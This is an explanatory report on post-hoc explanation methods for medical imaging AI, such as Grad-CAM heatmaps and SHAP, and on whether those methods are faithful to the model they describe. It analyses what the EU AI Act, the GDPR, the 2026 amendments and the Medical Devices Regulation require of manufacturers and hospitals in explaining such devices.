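# Explainability requirements for medical AI and the reliability of explanation methods

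## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why do regulators ask for one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output, produced by a separate procedure after the model has given its answer. In medical imaging it is usually a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the output most. Developers attach such explanations to models whose calculations nobody can follow.

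For example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described in *CheXNet* a neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap. They trained it on images from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, whose labels were extracted automatically from the original radiology reports. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387.

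Suppose a hospital uses a product of this kind. A patient comes in with a cough, and the radiologist's screen shows "pneumonia, 83%" and a red patch over the lower right lung. The radiologist has to accept or reject the finding based only on the X-ray, the number and the red patch.

### Why nobody can read the network directly

The CheXNet network has 121 layers. The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values. Each layer then passes small grids of numbers, called weights, over the previous layer's output, multiplying and adding. The results are feature maps, grids that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. A weighted sum of the last feature maps gives the probability.

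The developer can print out every weight, but there are millions of them, and no single one stands for "fluid in the lung". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its owner keeps it secret or if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep networks are usually too complicated to comprehend, even when their code is published.

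An inherently interpretable model is one whose own calculation a person can read and follow. Rudin's example is a three-rule model that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, yet predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke-prediction model that matches the most accurate machine-learning algorithms and is as easy to read as a conventional clinical score. A doctor can redo such a calculation by hand, notice that it omits something important about the patient, and adjust for it.

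A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so the two can disagree. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user still does not know whether a given case belongs to the other 10%. The logic is hard to fault, but how much the problem matters depends on where the errors fall and how large they are.

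Rudin would have developers build interpretable models instead. This is easier for tables of patient data than for images, where, as Rudin grants, interpretability is much harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Researchers thought attention weights, which record how much a network draws on each part of its input, were inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this. Rudin's proposal is also less relevant to products already on sale. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (an article on US device regulation) points out that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration use black-box models, and that explaining these currently requires post-hoc methods.

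### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the most common heatmap method in studies with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 of them, more than any of the other 32 methods.

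Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th map, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$, and $y$ for the network's score for pneumonia before its conversion into a probability. The gradient $\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how fast the score would rise if that one value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map gives the map a single weight:

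$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with every negative value set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Take a toy network with two feature maps of two by two cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients for the first map be 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Let those for the second be −0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, which average −0.25. The weighted sum is then

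$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left of the image is bright, the bottom left is faint and the right side is blank. The two cells on the right are blank for different reasons. In the bottom right, contributions for and against pneumonia cancelled out, while the top right counted against pneumonia on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values on purpose, because in a photograph of a cat and a dog, negative values for one animal probably belong to the other. But a radiologist might well want to see the evidence against pneumonia.

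A real map is not much finer than the toy one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used the same 121-layer design as CheXNet, and its last feature maps measure 7 by 7. That makes 49 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the shrunken image. On a film 35 centimetres wide, one cell is five centimetres across. The software stretches this grid over the whole X-ray and smooths it, so the red patch in the example has soft, anatomical-looking edges that contain nothing beyond those 49 numbers. (CheXNet itself used an older method, CAM, which takes the weights directly from the network's final layer. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM on networks built this way.)

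A heatmap also shows only a location in the image. Rudin gives the example of a husky picture whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

### Shapley values and other methods

Hospital decision support often works from a table of measurements instead of an image, and there the usual explanation is a list of contributions, one per measurement. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule for dividing the credit from game theory. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $f(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The share of feature $i$ is

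$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from fever and low blood oxygen. Its estimate is 10% without any information about the patient, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low oxygen alone, and 60% with both. Fever adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 20 points. Low oxygen adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its share is 30 points. The starting 10% plus the two shares equals the model's output of 60%.

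Fever alone raises this model's estimate by 10 points, but a doctor who reads "fever: +20" might conclude that it raises it by 20. The other 10 points are fever's share of a 20-point increase that occurs only when both signs are present, which the formula splits evenly between them. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only explanation consisting of a sum of separate shares that satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the output. The proof does not show whether a sum of separate shares is a good description of a model whose inputs act together.

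Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the procedure has to fill the gap. It commonly uses values from other patients and assumes that the features are independent, which produces some combinations of values that would rarely occur in a real patient. The number of subsets also doubles with each feature, reaching about 563 trillion for an image divided into 49 patches, so software normally computes an approximation.

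LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is a similar method. It cuts an image into patches, greys out random selections of them, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's outputs near the original image. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that patches can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no patch is responsible.

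Counterfactual explanations show the smallest change to the input that would reverse the model's output, for instance by altering an X-ray just enough that the model classifies it as "no pneumonia". Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, warn that people infer more from these explanations than they contain. For example, a loan applicant who learns that $14,000 in the account would have been enough assumes that $20,000 would be too, but this may be false if the model is complicated.

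Example-based explanations show the radiologist similar cases, or the training images that most affected the result. Some networks, such as ProtoPNet, have the comparison built in and classify an image by matching its parts to learned prototypes.

Concept-based explanations use terms that doctors use, rather than pixels. In one method, TCAV, a researcher collects images with and without a feature such as spiky nodule margins and finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets. The researcher then counts how often a step in that direction raises the score for cancer.

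Written rationales are sentences such as "opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia". In one common design, a second component learns from explanations that people wrote and then generates the text. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the resulting text is convincing but not guaranteed to describe the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That remark about written rationales depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model actually relied on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also quotes a warning that a faithful explanation is not the same as a good argument for the answer. A paragraph on why lobar opacity suggests pneumonia can be medically sound but unrelated to the calculation that produced "83%".

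Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. A model that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861 on the area under the curve, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other areas, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

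In the case of the patient with the cough, suppose the pneumonia software has learned to rely on that token. If the heatmap shows a red patch over the token, it is faithful but implausible, and the radiologist immediately sees that something is wrong and sets the output aside. If the red patch instead covers a faint shadow in the lower right lung, the heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, and the radiologist takes it as confirmation of the software's output.

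In the NIH images, on average about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that the cause is subtle traces of image processing or compression. A network could therefore draw on the lung region and still be responding to the scanner. A red patch over the lung would then correctly show which region the network used, but the radiologist would be wrong about why it used that region. Cinà and colleagues similarly point out that highlighting a kidney does not show whether the machine has recognised it as a kidney.

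Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, since people act on it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, observes that such an explanation looks identical to a faithful one. Inspection therefore cannot detect it. Asking experts to grade explanations does not solve this, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

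Developers still grade explanations by how plausible they look to clinicians. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly. The score is a fair measure of how sensible the maps look in those cases, but it doesn't cover images the model misclassified.

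Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations written by language models, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is not. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. They would rather researchers established how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the job.

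### What people want explanations for

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction from trusting a model, and explanations are used for both. The radiologist with the coughing patient wants to check one output immediately, using one heatmap. A developer looking for faults can go through hundreds of heatmaps and will see a pattern, such as red patches over metal tokens, even if many of the maps are wrong. A method can therefore be good enough for the developer but not for the radiologist. Cinà and colleagues think this worry applies mainly to images. If an explanation of a risk score singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can consider whether they make sense.

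Patients need a different kind of explanation. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* discusses the EU's data protection law, which lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The paper quotes an interpretation in which this means an account of how developers chose the model, what data they collected, which features they considered and what effects they expect, none of which a heatmap shows. Explanations may also help settle who is responsible after an error, since radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgements even where legal liability extends to the hospital and the manufacturer.

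Some critics doubt that medical AI needs explanations. They argue that doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials even when nobody knows how the drugs work, and could treat AI the same way. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that a diagnostic tool is less like a pill than like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong.

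Regulators also reason that accuracy figures describe how often a device errs across many patients, while a person expected to overrule its mistakes has to judge the individual patient. The EU's AI Act therefore requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output and that people be able to oversee the system. Checking a single output is the use of explanations closest to this duty of oversight, and it is the main focus of this report.

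The obvious way to meet such a requirement for a black-box device is to add a heatmap, but there is no standard test that the heatmap must pass. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) had to use expert judgement to rate explanation methods against the EU AI Act, because there is no general measure of faithfulness and related properties that works across methods. A manufacturer may therefore meet a duty to make its device understandable with a tool whose accuracy is unknown.

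## What does EU law require to be explained?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or recruitment. Others are high-risk because they are products already covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR). Under Article 6(1), AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic imaging software needs that assessment, so the radiologist's pneumonia software is high-risk through Annex I. Whether a system is high-risk through Annex I or Annex III matters much more to the patient than to the manufacturer.

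The Act divides the duties between the provider (here the manufacturer), which places the system on the market, and the deployer (here the hospital), which uses it under its own authority. Under the Act, a radiologist on the hospital's staff is normally neither of these, but the person the hospital assigns to oversee the system.

For medical devices, these duties apply only from 2 August 2028. They will generally not cover products already on the market by then, unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design.

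### Transparency and instructions for use (Article 13)

Article 13(1) requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for a deployer to be able to interpret the output and make proper use of it. Under the same paragraph, the amount of transparency required depends on what the provider and the deployer need to meet their other duties. Software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist may therefore need less than software that proposes a diagnosis.

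The rest of the Article concerns the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Providers always have to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy they found in testing, and any known circumstances that could reduce the accuracy or endanger health. Two more items deal with explanation, and both are conditional:

- "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps to explain its output (point (b)(iv));
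- "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (point (b)(vii)).

The Act does not define when these items apply. Point (b)(iv) concerns what the system can do, so it is most naturally read as requiring a manufacturer to describe heatmaps if its software draws them, but nothing if the software displays only "pneumonia, 83%". The condition in point (b)(vii) probably exempts very little, because someone has to interpret almost every diagnostic output.

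Point (d) unconditionally requires the instructions to describe the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that make the output easier to interpret. This seems to presuppose that such measures exist. Annex IV, which lists what goes into the manufacturer's technical file, also requires an assessment of which of these measures the system needs. A manufacturer can presumably conclude that a heatmap is unnecessary, but it has to write down why.

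Good instructions for the pneumonia software would state whether 83 out of 100 patients with a score of 83% had pneumonia, which patients and X-ray machines the manufacturer tested it on, and whether its accuracy falls on X-rays taken at the bedside. They would also warn that the red patch is coarse and shows only a location. This information helps the radiologist interpret the output but doesn't explain why this patient scored 83%.

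### Human oversight (Article 14)

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14(4) sets out what this means for the person doing the overseeing. "As appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable that person to:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
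- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too heavily, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available";
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

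Points (a) and (e) can be met without explaining individual outputs. A radiologist can learn a system's limitations from the instructions and from training, and a hospital can monitor its operation by comparing its outputs with later diagnoses. A stop button matters for a machine that acts continuously, such as an insulin pump, but it hardly matters for software that has finished running by the time the radiologist sees the result.

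Point (c) is the only place in Article 14 that mentions interpretation tools, which clearly include heatmaps. But it mentions them only as an example, and only those that are "available". The Commission's 2021 draft was a little stronger, since under it providers had to take such tools into account "in particular". The word "correctly" stayed in the text through every draft, so a heatmap that leads radiologists to misread the output does not help the provider comply with point (c).

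Point (d) is easy to satisfy formally, because any software that lets the radiologist type a different diagnosis allows an override. Deciding when to override is harder. The radiologist can at least look at the coughing patient's X-ray and form an independent opinion, but a ward doctor who receives a sepsis risk score calculated from forty measurements has no comparable way to check it. The Act applies the same words to both situations, and "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves the provider to work out what each one requires.

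### What the automation bias clause can enforce

The AI Act names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that Article 14(4)(b) imposes a duty about awareness. The provider has to enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, but the clause does not require anyone to show that the overseer is less biased.

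Awareness is an odd target because much of the bias has other causes, and Laux and Ruschemeier single out the system's design and the context in which people use it. A radiologist with sixty films left at the end of a shift may know about automation bias and still accept an output of "pneumonia, 83%" after a glance. The hospital controls staffing and workload, but the clause is addressed to the manufacturer. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this uneven division of responsibility.

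Enforcement is also difficult. An authority can easily check whether the manufacturer put a warning in the manual or a training module in the software, but it is much harder to establish that automation bias occurred. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the radiologist accepts its output in all 100. The radiologist might have made some of the 10 errors alone, because the film was ambiguous. To separate those errors from the ones the software caused, someone has to compare readings made with and without it, in cases where the true diagnosis is known. A later section covers such experiments, but Article 14 does not expressly require manufacturers to run them.

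Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. Short of that, they propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for the result. Article 9 may offer another route, because it obliges providers to identify foreseeable risks to health and to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. Over-reliance on a diagnostic tool is surely a foreseeable risk, so an authority could treat an interface that encourages it as a failure of risk management. This would demand more of providers than a warning in the manual, but it is uncertain whether authorities will read Article 9 this way.

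### Accuracy (Article 15)

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Article sets no accuracy requirement for explanations.

The Act's definition of performance supports the same conclusion. Article 3(18) defines it as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. If the intended purpose is to detect pneumonia, the manufacturer measures how often the software detects pneumonia. The heatmap doesn't affect this measurement, so it could be wrong for every patient and the declared accuracy would still be correct.

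Two provisions could narrow this gap. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales materials. If a manufacturer advertises that its heatmap "shows where the disease is", localisation arguably becomes part of the intended purpose, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the software can do it. Locating the disease is still different from reporting what the network relied on. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". This wording allows a benchmark for faithfulness but does not require one.

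### The hospital's duties (Article 26)

Hospitals must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the manufacturer.

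Article 26 does not oblige a hospital to obtain an explanation of each output or to test the explanations that come with the product. "Necessary support" could plausibly include enough time to read the film, which would address part of Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint, but the Act does not specify this. A hospital that follows an instruction to "consult the heatmap before accepting a finding" meets its duty to follow instructions even if the heatmap is useless.

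Article 4 of the Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough knowledge of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of such knowledge. Article 26 separately requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained, so a radiology department cannot rely on the softer wording in Article 4.

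### Does the Act require an explanation of every output?

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what these provisions require. Some think a high-risk system must explain each output, while others think good instructions and workable oversight are enough.

In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, Sovrano and three colleagues (2022) took the demanding view that the draft Act set minimum requirements for explainability, and discussed how to measure whether technical explanations meet them. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, whose ratings of explanation methods appear in the previous section, also assess the methods against "explainability requirements" in the final Act.

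The text gives this view some support. Article 13(1) is about interpreting "a system's output", which is one result for one patient. Article 14(4)(d) is about deciding "in any particular situation", and general accuracy figures do not settle that decision for an individual patient. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding by themselves, also support this view. Recital 72 presents transparency as a response to the opacity of some AI systems and states that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Recital 27 describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability".

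Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), some of them European Commission staff, argued the opposite in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They held that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither requires explanation methods nor bans black-box systems. They also noted that explanation methods are still being researched and have technical limitations. They were writing about the draft, but the final text supports their argument at least as well, since it includes the phrases "where applicable", "for example" and "as appropriate and proportionate".

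The drafting history also supports them. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a version of Article 13 that defined transparency much more strictly. Providers would have had to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable, and users would have had to be able to explain the system's decisions to the people affected. The final Act contains neither requirement. This evidence is limited, because negotiators drop text for many reasons and the Court of Justice also looks at a law's purpose.

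What the law requires depends largely on the meaning of "interpret". Doctors interpret blood tests every day without an explanation of the individual result. They need to know what the test measures, what range is normal, and what else can raise the value. If interpreting an AI output is similar, instructions can be enough. The comparison is less apt when nobody knows what the software is measuring. A doctor who sees a raised troponin level knows that the test detects a protein from heart muscle, but a doctor using the pneumonia software may not know whether it detected pneumonia or a metal token.

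On balance, the text supports a duty that varies with the device rather than a general duty to explain every output. "Sufficiently transparent" has to mean transparent enough for someone to oversee the system, which depends on what else that person can check. The radiologist can check the output against the X-ray, but the ward doctor with the sepsis score has little except the score, so a court could reasonably conclude that the manufacturer must supply something more. This could be a post-hoc explanation, but it could also be a model that the doctor can read, or a reliable warning that the patient is unlike those on whom the manufacturer tested the software.

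Technical standards would normally settle much of this in practice, because the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. But the standards for high-risk AI are late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for amending the Act in 2026.

### What the patient can ask for

Article 86 of the Act creates a right to an explanation. A person can request one from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

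But the right covers only the systems listed in Annex III. The pneumonia software is high-risk through Annex I, so the patient with the cough has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the diagnosis. Article 26(11), which requires people to be told that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them, also covers only Annex III systems. So the Act does not require the hospital to tell the patient about the software, though national rules on informed consent may require more.

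Annex III does cover some healthcare systems, including those for triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and setting prices in health insurance. A system can be on both lists, and under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, it then follows the assessment procedure in device law. A triage tool in an emergency department may therefore be a medical device and still fall within Article 86. It is less clear whether Article 86 covers software that moves a suspected stroke to the top of a radiologist's worklist. Such software performs triage in the ordinary sense, but it sorts images rather than deciding which patient a doctor treats first.

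Even where Article 86 applies, a heatmap would be a poor answer, because the hospital has to explain what part the AI played and why the hospital decided as it did. "The software flagged your scan as urgent, but a doctor looked at it and disagreed because the shadow was an old scar" would meet this requirement without any technical account of the network.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a separate right to information, which the AI Act leaves intact. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to know that such decision-making exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

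The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, and the agency claimed this was a trade secret. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not meet this requirement, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, might. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

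The ruling's phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act. An agency that gave customers a plausible story unrelated to the real calculation would not comply. But the ruling does not require a particular method, and the Court had in mind facts that a customer can recognise, such as income or payment history, whereas learning which pixels would have had to be darker for a different result would not help a patient.

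The larger limit for radiology is the word "solely". If a radiologist reads the X-ray and uses the software as a second opinion, the decision is not solely automated, and the right recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not clearly apply. In December 2023, however, the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that a radiologist who approves whatever the software proposes does the same. To succeed, the patient would need evidence of how the department really works, and would have to show that the ruling applies even though the radiologist, unlike the lender, can examine the original evidence.

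The GDPR matters more when no doctor reads the scan. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A wrong "normal" can delay treatment, so there is a good case that such a report is an automated decision with significant effects. Article 22(4) would then also require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the decision uses health data.

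Patients who suspect that a manufacturer or hospital has broken the AI Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85. A complaint could lead to an investigation or a fine, but it does not entitle them to an explanation.

### The amendments of 2026

The high-risk rules for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date by a year. It kept medical devices under the high-risk rules but added a way to reduce those requirements.

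The new Article 2(13) allows "the application of specific requirements or obligations" in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 to be limited on two conditions. The product-safety law concerned must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement in question, and the limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are secondary rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must specify the AI systems concerned, the requirements being limited, and the conditions and extent of each limitation.

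The Commission must compare individual requirements, so it cannot declare that the MDR as a whole is as good as the AI Act. To limit the automation bias clause, for example, it would have to identify requirements in device law that protect patients from over-reliance equally well. The next section considers whether device law contains any. The text does not explain how to measure equivalence, so one could argue that a general duty to reduce the risks of use is equivalent to a specific clause about bias.

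The Commission's power to limit provisions does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people to oversee the pneumonia software even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duty under Article 14 to make oversight possible. A radiologist could then be responsible for supervising a device whose manufacturer no longer had to meet Article 14 in full.

The amendments also address a shortage of assessors. Under certain conditions, notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before sale, may use their existing designation to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules apply to medical devices, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

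### The proposal to move medical devices out of most of the Act

A separate bill would go much further. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published COM(2025) 1023, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the rules for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). The bill aims to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's official summary (2025).

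Article 4 of the bill would move the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. AI medical devices would still be called high-risk, but Article 2(2) of the Act applies only a few provisions to products in Section B, and Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 are not among them. The duties of transparency, oversight and declared accuracy would therefore no longer apply directly to the pneumonia software or the hospital that uses it.

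Products covered by Section B are still meant to face some such requirements. Section B already lists laws on aircraft and cars, and according to recital 27 of the 2026 amendments, these laws should incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Device law could do the same. But "in due course" sets no deadline, and the hospital's duties are in Article 26, outside that range, so they might not be replaced.

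Manufacturers favour a single set of rules. *La industria europea pide una vía regulatoria única para la IA sanitaria* (Redacción Médica, October 2026) reported that industry organisations were calling for the AI Act's requirements to become part of device law, to avoid duplication and speed up access to new products. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, has supported the move to Section B.

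Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, argued against a similar move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), after members of Parliament proposed it during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. The organisation warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but escape "meaningful high-risk obligations", and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The final Omnibus left devices in Section A.

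The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) also opposes the change. It points out that Article 8(2) of the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the paperwork for both laws, and that the Commission has published guidance on how the two fit together. These points are a reasonable answer to the complaint about duplicate documents, but less so to manufacturers' objections to the additional requirements themselves.

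Testing organisations share CPME's position, though they have a commercial interest in more testing. TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies, several of which assess medical devices as notified bodies. In September 2026 its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned against using the device reform as cover for a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband criticised "exceptions from the AI Act" in the reform. These two sources suggest that the move to Section B survived in some form, but neither shows what safeguards the committee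 attached to it.

The committee's vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text of the bill. Until they do, manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether Articles 13 to 15 will apply to their devices in full, in part or not at all. The MDR applies to the pneumonia software in any case.

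## What must medical devices prove, and does it cover their explanations?

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must show that a device is safe and achieves its intended purpose. The manufacturer writes the intended purpose, so it strongly influences whether an explanation, such as a red patch on the radiologist's screen, needs its own evidence.

### Intended purpose and risk class

If the manufacturer of the pneumonia software describes it as "estimating the probability of pneumonia on a chest X-ray", it has to show that the probabilities are accurate. If it describes the same software as "detecting and locating opacities that suggest pneumonia", the heatmap's red patch becomes a result, and the manufacturer must also show how often the patch is in the right place. A manufacturer that wants to display a heatmap without testing it therefore has a reason to choose the first wording and add that the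 heatmap is for information only.

Article 7 of the MDR prohibits labels, instructions and advertising that mislead users by attributing to a device properties it does not have. A manufacturer whose brochure says the heatmap "shows how the AI reached its conclusion" is claiming that the heatmap is faithful. If it isn't, the brochure arguably already breaks device law. But an authority would first have to show that the heatmap was unfaithful, and there is no standard test for that.

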